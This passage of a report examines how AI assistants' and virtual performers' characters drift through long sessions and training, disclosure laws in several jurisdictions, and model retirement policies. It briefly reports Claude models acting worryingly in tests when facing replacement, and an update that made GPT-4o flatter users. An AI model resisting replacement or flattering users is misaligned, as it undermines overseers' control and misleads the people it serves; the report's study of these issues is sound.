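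A model asked about its favourite programming language might say it had no preferences after a session of filler, but choose Python after hours of real debugging. A judge model rated how far each answer kept to an assistant's usual reserved manner, on a scale from 0 to 3. The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. In some models the drift was already present at the first point the researchers tested and did not build up steadily afterwards. Summarising the session to save space, as these tools do automatically, did not reliably remove the drift.

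Differences between the two studies may explain the apparent contradiction with Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed in character when they talked about code. Ding and colleagues ran far longer sessions and interrupted the work to ask personal questions, whereas Lu and colleagues mostly measured replies about the code itself. A model might remain a normal assistant while fixing a bug and still answer a question about its tastes more freely than usual.

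How much a fondness for Python matters is also debatable, since some users would find it charming. The main analysis used only five questions, all about the model as a programmer, and with the full set of 25, the drift was smaller in 22 of the 23 models. Different judge models agreed only moderately on the exact scores. But the same long sessions also led models to ignore formatting instructions in ordinary chat and to write much more than necessary, which could break a program that relies on the output.

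A short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected kind of answer reversed the drift in nearly all the models tested. Comparison exchanges suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption rather than the reminder, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most.

### Drift through training

Companies rarely explain how they train a character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published their own method in *Open Character Training* and tested it on three small open models. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

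Training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model answers a set of prompts with the constitution provided, the small model answers them without it, and training teaches the small model to prefer the larger one's answers. In the second, the small model writes 10,000 texts about its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers train it on those. This stage is meant to teach details that the constitution leaves out.

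Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly models held a persona by telling them to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a standard assistant. Trained models kept their personas best on average. In another test, the model had to continue from a bland reply by its untrained original, and a classifier judged whether it returned to its persona. Models with both stages of training scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84 for the first stage alone.

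A system prompt can therefore give a model a character quickly, but the model can easily lose it. People who tried to recreate a lost companion by writing instructions for another chatbot could use only this weaker method.

The study also describes a way to measure drift without access to activations. Maiya and colleagues told a model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it in its reply without naming it. A judge then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training with the loving constitution. A developer could also compare a model's rankings before and after any other training to find unintended changes in its traits.

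Maiya and colleagues report that only the malicious persona had much effect on the models' general abilities. In their figures, however, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent with the loving persona and to 47.9 with one devoted to human flourishing and telling hard truths. Both drops are well outside the margin of error. The other two models' scores changed little or rose slightly with the loving persona, so kindness doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful, but Qwen's result is a reason for companies that train for warmth to test for accuracy as well. The same model that taught the personas also judged several of the results, which may have made the method look better than it is.

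How the constitution describes a trait seems to matter. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is ("I am risk-averse") over giving it rules for particular situations. Anthropic now takes a similar approach. The paper's method worked less well on Qwen models than on Gemma.

A company may successfully train a model to have a certain character, then damage that character with later training for another purpose. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets out a test of this problem. Researchers first train gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then reward it for misbehaving. The constitution includes rules about honesty and avoiding harm, along with a preference for certain cheeses. The original model didn't have this preference, so researchers can easily measure it and use it to track how strongly the model follows the constitution. It is hard to tell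 how much honesty the constitution added because the original model was already somewhat honest.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an assistant is warmer than the old one. The developer gives both versions the same 200 prompts and has a judge score every reply for warmth from 0 to 100. In this invented example, the old version averages 42 and the new one 48, each with a standard deviation of 15.

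The standard error of the difference is the amount by which the gap would typically vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with other prompts:

√(15²/200 + 15²/200) = 1.5

The difference of 6 points is four standard errors. If the versions were equally warm, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests, so the developer can be confident that the change is real. If anything, this calculation overstates the standard error, because both versions answered the same prompts, and a prompt that gets a warm reply from one will often get a warm reply from the other. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 1.06 instead of 1.5.

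However, the six-point change is modest compared with the ordinary variation between replies, at 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reply from the new version is warmer than a random reply from the old one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the versions were equally warm. Someone who saw one reply from each would often misjudge which version is warmer.

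With enough prompts, a developer can detect almost any change. With 20,000 prompts for each version, the standard error falls to 0.15, so a shift of 0.6 points would also be four standard errors, although nobody would notice it. The number of standard errors shows how certain the change is, and the number of points or standard deviations shows how big it is. Neither measures whether users care. Someone who reads dozens of replies a day might well notice a steady 6-point shift after a few weeks, but to find out, the developer would have to let people compare the versions without knowing which is which.

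An average can also hide an important change. Suppose the score measures agreement with the user, and 180 of the prompts are everyday requests while in the other 20 someone describes a delusion. If the new version scores 5 points lower on each everyday request and 45 points higher on each delusion, the decreases and increases both total 900 points, so the average stays at 42. Yet the new version is much more likely to confirm a person's delusions.

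In this case, a wider spread of scores would be a warning sign. If both groups of prompts started with the same average and spread, the standard deviation would rise from 15 to about 21. Reporting the delusion prompts separately, and choosing such groups before seeing the results, would be safer still. A developer who tests 53 traits and flags every difference larger than two standard errors should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing has changed.

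Automatic monitoring after release can catch some of what tests miss. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week, after monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of replies. Monitoring of this kind would be unlikely to detect that an assistant had stopped making jokes.

A test with 200 separate prompts also cannot detect drift that appears only later in a conversation. To find it, a developer would have to replay long conversations with each version, including emotional ones like those in which Lu and colleagues' models drifted most.

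## What people are told about the persona and its changes

A company that measures a change in its assistant's character does not have to publish the result. An audience might want to know four things about a persistent persona: that it is artificial, who performs or runs it, who pays for what it says, and that someone has changed it. Whoever controls the persona can disclose any one of these without disclosing the others.

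Luka and OpenAI never hid that Replika and ChatGPT were software, or who ran them, yet both companies changed the characters' behaviour without warning. Kizuna AI's owner, by contrast, publicised her new voices but presented her as an artificial intelligence and did not name her performer.

Paid recommendations need their own disclosure because payment affects how much weight a recommendation deserves. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, in labelled boxes separate from the replies. The labels cover only those boxes, so if a company paid to have its product favoured in the replies themselves, users could not distinguish the paid preference from ordinary advice unless OpenAI told them.

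### Lil Miquela

Lil Miquela appeared on Instagram in April 2016 as Miquela Sousa, a 19-year-old Brazilian-American from California. She was a digital figure in ordinary photographs, wearing real clothes and often beside real people. For two years her followers argued about whether she was computer-generated or a real woman with heavily edited pictures, and nobody publicly took responsibility for the account.

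In April 2018 Brud, a Los Angeles start-up, staged a quarrel between two computer-generated characters it ran, Miquela and Bermuda. Bermuda appeared to hack Miquela's account and demanded that she tell the truth. Miquela then wrote that she was not human, and complained that her managers at Brud had lied to her about her origins.

Followers learned from the story that Miquela was artificial, but they learned much less about who wrote her, because Brud, which was writing the story, appeared in it as a dishonest manager. Miquela also called herself a robot, although people wrote her posts and artists made her pictures. Anyone who took this confession literally still had a false belief about what she was.

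Miquela had already promoted fashion by then. In February 2018 she posted animations for Prada's Milan show, when followers could see which brand she was helping but not who was behind her. In May 2019 she kissed the model Bella Hadid in a Calvin Klein advert. By that time it was obvious that Miquela was invented, and the sponsor was obvious too. Critics accused the brand of using a pretend same-sex attraction to sell clothes, and Calvin Klein apologised.

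That December, Miquela described in a video how a stranger had sexually assaulted her in a shared taxi. The singer Kehlani was among those who objected. The critics knew the assault was fictional and were angry with the people who had decided to make it part of her story, so telling them again that she was artificial would have been useless.

The US Federal Trade Commission revised its endorsement guides in 2023 to state clearly that an endorser can be a virtual influencer. The guides explain how the commission applies the general ban on deceptive advertising, so a company that pays for a virtual influencer's praise should disclose the payment. But a virtual influencer can't try a face cream, and disclosing the payment doesn't make clear whose opinion the praise is, if it is anyone's.

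The blockchain company Dapper Labs bought Brud in 2021. A character like Miquela can change owners without visibly changing, so a follower who had once found out who ran her could later be wrong.

### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated actress, and her makers were open about it from the start. Dutch actor and producer Eline Van der Velden's companies, Particle6 and the AI studio Xicoia, created the character, who appeared in a short comedy sketch in the summer of 2025. That September, Van der Velden presented her at an industry event during the Zurich Film Festival and said talent agents were interested in signing her.

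Actors were furious, and some called for a boycott of any agency that signed Tilly. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said on 30 September that she was not an actor and that the program behind her was trained on the work of countless professionals without their consent or payment. The union also reminded producers that its contracts generally require them to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Van der Velden answered that Tilly was a creative work, not a replacement for a human being.

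The actors' main complaint was about authorship, and naming the company could not resolve it. An agency can credit the one performer behind a VTuber, but a generated actress may owe a little to thousands of people whose performances were in the training data. Mara Wilson, who starred in *Matilda* as a child, asked why nobody had hired one of the young women whose faces had been used to create Tilly. The Scottish actor Briony Monroe later said that she recognised herself in the character. Particle6 denied using her likeness and said it had designed Tilly from scratch. Outsiders can't judge who is right without a record of what the model was trained on.

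It is harder to know what audiences thought. SAG-AFTRA claimed that audiences were not interested in computer-generated performances, but the union represents people whose jobs are at stake, and hardly anyone had yet seen Tilly act. Neuro-sama's fans also know that she is an AI, but she entertains them as one, whereas Van der Velden was offering Tilly for parts that human actors could have played. Both characters were disclosed as AI, so the reaction seems to have depended on what each was intended to do.

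### What the law in America requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video-game characters that keep to the game, and simple voice assistants. The first exemption does not obviously cover ChatGPT and Claude, because people use them for company as well as for code.

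Under SB 243, the operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. An adult who signs up for an app that openly sells AI companions may therefore never be entitled to this notice. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

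On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law also amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notices, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone, including adults, the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

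SB 1119 also requires operators to assess the risks to children before they release new products, and apparently before they release substantially changed ones. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as moving safety into product development. A company could therefore have to assess a change to a character without having to tell the people who talk to that character.

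New York's rule for AI companions is simpler and applies to adults and minors alike. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, and repeat this at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). The opening notice need not be given more than once a day. The rule took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

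New York's exemptions are looser than California's. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* reports that New York exempts systems used *primarily* for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant therefore has a better argument for exemption in New York than in California, even if some of its customers have fallen in love with it.

New York has a separate law on synthetic performers in advertising, in force since 9 June 2026. A business that produces an advert for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in it. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that this duty applies even if the advert misleads nobody. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* explains that the law covers digital figures meant to look like human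 performers but not like any identifiable person. It might well cover a lifelike figure such as Lil Miquela, but probably not a VTuber with cat ears.

The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. These sums are small for a national advertiser, though bad publicity could cost more. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* notes that the law does not prescribe wording for the disclosure, and that it exempts audio-only adverts and promotion for films, games and other expressive works that use the synthetic performer in the same way. A trailer for a film starring Tilly Norwood would therefore need no label in New York, but a shampoo advert showing her would. The label would not have to name Particle6 or anyone whose work was used to train the model.

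### Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people are informed they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The article also requires providers to mark generated content in a form that machines can detect, and people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the result is artificial. For plainly artistic or fictional work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough.

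The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An invented anime character will usually fall outside this definition. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would allow extra time under this article only for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market. They would not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

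China has the most detailed rules for AI companions. Five government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and educational tools unless those also offer such interaction. The measures do not mention foreign providers and are unlikely to reach companies operating from abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

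Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. If a user seems to be becoming excessively dependent, the provider must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. Providers must also remind users how long they have spent on the service after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins treat this time reminder as a response to signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the measures (2026) contains no such condition, so the reminder seems to apply to every user.

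The measures also regulate character directly. A provider may not pander to users so much that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships, and it may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. A Chinese company with a companion as agreeable as GPT-4o might have to make it less agreeable. Its users could then be in much the same position as Replika's users were after the Italian order.

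Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported on the day the rules took effect that three large providers, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently announced the suspension of their AI agent features.

Fines are usually between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, rising to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. Fines in New York could in theory reach that amount in two days. But Chinese authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a far greater threat to a company with millions of users.

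A second set of Chinese rules would cover virtual performers. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on "digital virtual humans" on 3 April 2026. In a guide for retailers, the lawyer Huang Chunlin explains that the draft imposes labelling duties and that its definition includes avatars driven by a real person as well as those driven by a computer. The consultation closed on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. Labels for VTubers would need careful wording, because "digital human" could mislead viewers into thinking that no real person is performing.

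### Does anyone have to announce a change of character?

None of these five sets of rules requires a controller to tell users that a character's personality has changed. China's measures come closest, since Article 20 requires a provider to give users advance notice when it stops offering a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it could not warn them. Soulmate's users would have had a right to such notice. It is less clear that a provider would have to give notice if it retired one character but kept the app running, because the article refers to the service.

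Article 22 requires the provider to carry out a safety assessment if new technology brings about a major change in the service, and to send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Users don't receive the report. Another provision lets users copy their chat records, and a copy made before a companion is lost would help someone trying to rebuild it elsewhere.

| Rules | In force | What people must be told | Penalty | Must users hear of a changed character? |
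|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is not human, if they might be misled; known minors in every case, with three-hourly reminders | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | No |
| New York, AI companions | 5 November 2025 | That they are not communicating with a human, at the start and every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
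| New York, advertising | 9 June 2026 | That an advert contains a synthetic performer | $1,000, then $5,000 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI, unless obvious; that a deepfake is artificial | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover | No |
| China, human-like services | 15 July 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI; how long they have used it; that a service is ending | Up to 200,000 yuan, or closure of the service | No; the regulator receives an assessment of major changes |

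Lawmakers have mostly regulated whether audiences are told that a persona is artificial. New York's advertising law, for example, requires advertisers to disclose artificial performers in paid adverts. A duty to announce changes to a persona may come from European consumer law, which has rules on altered digital services, although they were not written with personalities in mind.

### Experiments with labels

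If the law protects only the first disclosure, how people respond to that disclosure matters. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that people see a conversation partner as less caring when it is labeled as AI, but that what it says can still influence them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants read supportive responses written by a language model, but the researchers told some of them that a human was the author. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Because an AI wrote the responses in both cases, the label must explain the difference.

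*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) relates more closely to attachment. In two randomised studies with 492 participants in total, people exchanged personal information in writing and received answers from either a human or a language model. In emotional conversations, the model's answers created more closeness than real people's answers when participants believed their partner was human. Labelling the partner as AI reduced the closeness but did not remove it.

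Labels had less effect on persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told one group that an expert AI had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

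"No significant difference" leaves room for a small one. Suppose the groups were equal, with about 534 people each, and that individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be

20 × √(2/534) ≈ 1.2 points.

The study could easily have missed a 2-point reduction in persuasion from the label, about a fifth of the average effect. It is good evidence against a large protective effect, such as cutting persuasion in half.

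In all three experiments, participants had short encounters with an AI they had no history with, so the results apply best to the first notice a new user sees. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year already knows it is an AI and became attached anyway. To learn how a reminder every three hours affects that person, researchers would have to randomly assign reminders among established users and follow them for months.

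### Why people can know and still be attached

Officials often justify reminders by saying that users may become confused. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese academic quoted by Xinhua, says the system should tell users, "This is a machine, not a real person," when they start to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships. Some users probably need this, especially young children and people experiencing delusions.

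But many people, including Neuro-sama's fans, become attached without making that mistake, just as readers cry over characters in novels without believing that anyone has died. How a companion treats its user seems to affect the user's feelings more directly than what the companion is. A companion that remembers a bad day at work and asks about it the next morning is pleasant to talk to, whatever its user believes about machine consciousness.

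Being artificial can also be part of the attraction. A person who is ashamed of something may find it easier to tell a chatbot *because* no human is listening. (Whether that is true is another matter, since the company may store the conversation and staff may be able to read it. A notice about who can see the messages would be more useful to such a person than a notice that the companion is not human.)

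The first disclosure is still worth requiring. It prevents people from being deceived into giving time, money or affection to a person who doesn't exist, and it works best at the start, before they have given much. The other three help later. Users who know who runs the character know where to complain, and those who know about a payment can discount the advice. Notice of a change gives people time to save conversations or finish a project, and spares them from wondering whether they imagined the difference.

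### When reminders may do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated reminders could hurt some of the people they are supposed to protect. A lonely or distressed user may feel more alone when told again that their only confidant is not human. They base this argument on earlier research and did not test the reminders themselves, so their paper gives a reason for caution but does not show how often such harm occurs. The concern is especially relevant to China's rule, which directs extra reminders to users who already show signs of dependence.

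How often people get a notice only roughly matches how much they need one. Under New York's rule, someone who talks to a companion for seven hours without a break gets a notice at the start and two more, after three and six hours. Someone who opens the app 20 times in a day for ten minutes each time may get only one, although this could equally be a sign of dependence. People will probably also stop reading a notice they see every day in the same words.

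California's notice to minors tells them that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The suggestion of a break could be useful to a teenager who is still chatting at 2 a.m. and already knows the chatbot isn't human, because it can interrupt them in a way that repeating a known fact can't.

Whether the character or the company delivers the reminder may also matter. New York allows a spoken or written notice, and China allows its two-hour reminder to appear in the dialogue or in a pop-up window. If an affectionate companion announces in its own voice that it is only a machine, the user may feel rejected, much as Replika's users did in 2023. A banner from the company, outside the conversation, gives the same information without changing how the character behaves. In a crisis, such as when a user has just written about suicide, an operator should put the phone number of a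 human helpline first, because the user needs help more urgently than a reminder of what they are talking to.

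## Making changes of character accountable

The disclosure laws do not cover changes of personality. Users therefore depend on the companies' own policies, which are mostly for software developers, and on a European consumer law that does not mention personality but may cover it. Virtual performers have a longer history of character changes, but only some of its lessons apply to assistants.

### How far the comparison with performers holds

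Cover can close a hololive channel and OpenAI can withdraw a model without the audience's consent. People return to both for months or years and put time, money and affection into a character that someone else controls. That is enough to explain why some fans of Kizuna AI and some users of GPT-4o both complained that the new version was not the same character.

Kizuna AI's fans all watched the same videos, while ChatGPT's users each have their own conversations. A user who finds the assistant colder than usual can't easily tell whether the company has changed the model, the router has picked a different model, or the question was dull. Companies that make assistants therefore need to measure and announce changes that a virtual performer's fans would notice for themselves.

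An assistant also has no performer, so fans' complaint that Activ8 treated Kasuga unfairly has no counterpart for ChatGPT, unless a model can itself be wronged. There is also no performer who can leave and take the audience along, as Selen Tatsuki's did. Lai applies Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving a service) and voice (staying to protest). Users attached to GPT-4o believed that their companion existed only in that model, so a competitor's chatbot could not replace it and they could only protest. Lai calls this "platform-bound companionship" and considers it a risk that companies create when they tie a companion's identity to a system only they can run.

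People also rely on assistants in more practical ways. A viewer who finds a changed Neuro-sama boring loses an evening's entertainment, but a small firm that has built its work around a model's habits may spend days finding out why its results have changed. Developers also have a stronger duty to correct an assistant's faults. Vedal can leave Neuro-sama's bad arithmetic alone without harming anyone, but bad arithmetic is a fault in an assistant that does someone's accounts. The difference is one of degree, since Vedal has had to correct Neuro-sama too, by tightening her filter.

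Even so, the performers' history offers some lessons for AI assistants. Activ8, Luka and OpenAI all made matters worse by leaving people to guess what had happened and whether it was permanent. Activ8 did mark Kizuna AI's new versions, and the equivalent for assistants is clear version names. The tolerance of Neuro-sama's fans for changes to her is a less reliable guide, because her upgrades made her better and researchers mostly heard from fans who had stayed.

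### Advance notice

Advance notice gives users time to finish a project, test a replacement, save their conversations or say goodbye. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differ widely in how much notice they give developers who use their models through an API.

| Company | Stated minimum for developers | Recent example | Requests to the old model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4o: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 | Fail |
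| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 | Fail |
| Google | In 2025, "earliest" shutdown dates about a year after release | Gemini 3.7 Flash: replaced on 8 October 2026, 56 days after release | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

OpenAI gave developers three months' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, half the minimum in its own policy. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of retirements doesn't give such a reason. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3 in June 2025, six months ahead, but now gives close to its minimum notice. Its *Model deprecations* shows between 60 and 62 days for each of the seven models whose retirement it has scheduled since December 2025.

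A year earlier, Google's *Gemini deprecations* had listed stable models with about a year of guaranteed availability. The changelog in which Google announced the end of Gemini 3.7 Flash contains no earlier warning. In September 2026, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that, starting 1 December, it would redirect requests for two of them to newer models.

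Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that silent rerouting is worse than a shutdown, because a shutdown produces an error on the first day. Firerun was concerned with prices and software settings, but the argument is even stronger for personality, because a change of tone never produces an error message.

Ordinary users get less warning than developers. According to VentureBeat, developers had about three months to prepare for the removal of the API version that matched ChatGPT's GPT-4o. Subscribers who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 15 days, although Altman had promised them plenty of notice (Nairametrics, 2026).

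Longer notice uses computing power that a company could give to the new model. It could plausibly help users, but no experiment has measured whether a warning reduces distress over a changed assistant. Soulmate's users had a warning, which gave them time to record their companions, but many were still distressed. Notices can also be wrong. *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an emailed list of models due for shutdown, with a correction that another model was not being retired after all.

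### A public record and published tests

A public record lets people look up a change after they have noticed it. In January 2026 OpenAI listed a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality under the heading "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". Anyone who had found ChatGPT different that week could confirm the change and learn that OpenAI had made it by updating the system prompt.

Such a record takes almost no effort to keep, but it is often vague. Some readers will take the "measured" tone that OpenAI announced a month later to mean calmer, others colder. Some records don't mention character. When Google switched the Pro option in its Gemini app to Gemini 3.1 Pro, some users complained that the new model had less personality and empathy, according to TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again*. In its changelog for developers, Google described the model only as the "latest iteration"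 in its series.

Published drift tests, which compare the old and new versions' replies to the same prompts, would show in numbers how much a character had changed. OpenAI did something similar in private after users called GPT-5 blunt and distant. According to SQ Magazine, it added phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start" and found no increase in flattery in internal tests. Flattery was the right thing to test for, but outsiders could not check the result.

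These tests are cheap compared with training a model. The main danger is that a company will train its model to do well on prompts the company already knows, without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. An outside body could keep some of the prompts secret and replace them regularly. Developers can also run their own comparisons, though OpenAI scheduled its testing dashboard to close on 30 November 2026 and told them to move to a product called Promptfoo.

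### Keeping the old version available

A fixed version is a dated copy of a model that the company promises not to alter. A developer who requests "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" gets the same model every time, whatever OpenAI does to ChatGPT. Ordinary ChatGPT users had no such protection from OpenAI's repeated updates to GPT-4o. A fixed version preserves the model's faults as well as its appeal. It also covers only the model, so the company can still change an app's system prompt, router or memory.

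Temporary legacy access keeps an older model running beside its successor, as OpenAI did for subscribers who wanted GPT-4o. Each extra model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out. Frequent releases multiply that cost. Google released four Flash models for general use between 19 May and 2 September 2026, or one every 35 days on average. If it kept each model for six months after its successor arrived, the number of old Flash models in service would settle at about

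182 / 35 ≈ 5.

With a two-month overlap, it would have only one or two. Google could also reduce the number by releasing new models less often.

A company can save some of the cost by keeping the old model only for existing users. Luka did this when it restored its old companions in March 2023. Google did the same with its 2.5 models in September 2026, though about six weeks later it announced that it would retire two of them.

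A revert option, unlike legacy access, lets users return to the old character after trying the new one. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option reduced mourning over a companion that had turned cold but slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed. A company might avoid some of that unease by offering the option only to people who ask for it. It would still have to refuse anyone who missed behaviour it had removed for safety.

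OpenAI mostly offers style settings instead. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 added "Friendly", "Candid", "Quirky" and other styles to the earlier "Cynic", "Robot", "Listener" and "Nerd". One model with several styles is much cheaper to run than several models, but some users don't accept this substitute. Fortune (2026) quotes one who wrote that any model could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

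### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so Anthropic could use them to run an old model again.

Anthropic gives four reasons for caring about the retirement of its models. Some users value a particular model's character, and researchers may want to study it later. Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival in ethical ways, but it did worrying things when it had no such option. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

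Before retiring each model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial support page.

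Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and to developers on request. Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them but don't edit them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls interviews with models an imperfect way to learn their preferences, because the context and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers.

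Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitments as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but said Anthropic still needed to find practical ways to keep some access to old models. Preserved weights help future researchers more than they help someone who misses a model now, and they would be at risk if Anthropic closed. The company cites cost as its reason for not keeping every model in service. It made no promise to treat other models like Opus 3 and has since retired Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. At OpenAI, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated computing capacity to run a model after its shutdown date.

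### Exporting memories and settings

Export lets users take their conversations, saved memories and instructions to another service. Soulmate's users did this by hand in 2023, and China's rules for AI companions now let users copy their chat records. Lai recommends that companies design ways to carry parts of a relationship from one model to another.

GPT-4o's retirement showed the limits of this approach. Users kept their conversations when OpenAI switched them to newer models, yet many still felt that someone had gone. Written instructions also maintain a persona less reliably than training does, so exporting preserves facts, such as the name of a user's sister, better than it preserves the persona's manner.

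It also creates a privacy risk, because an export file may contain years of confessions and details about friends and relatives who never agreed to appear in it. A company could reduce the risk by letting users choose what to include and delete.

### Outside review and complaints

An outside reviewer can check whether a change did what the company said and whether the company had a good reason for it. Chinese providers already have to send a safety assessment to the regulator when new technology brings a major change in their service. Independent researchers can also test models without the company's permission, as Ding and colleagues did with 23 of them, but they can't see private conversations or the tests a company ran before release.

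The Italian order against Replika addressed real failings, but Luka's response also affected adults in countries where the order had no force. A review focused only on danger may miss the harm that a hurried correction does to other users, so reviewers should examine both.

A complaints process would give users an alternative to social media. Many apps already have a thumbs-down button, but ratings of single replies are a poor substitute, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Complaints about character should go to staff who can investigate them and explain their answers, just as Crypton felt obliged to explain why it refused requests to use Hatsune Miku.

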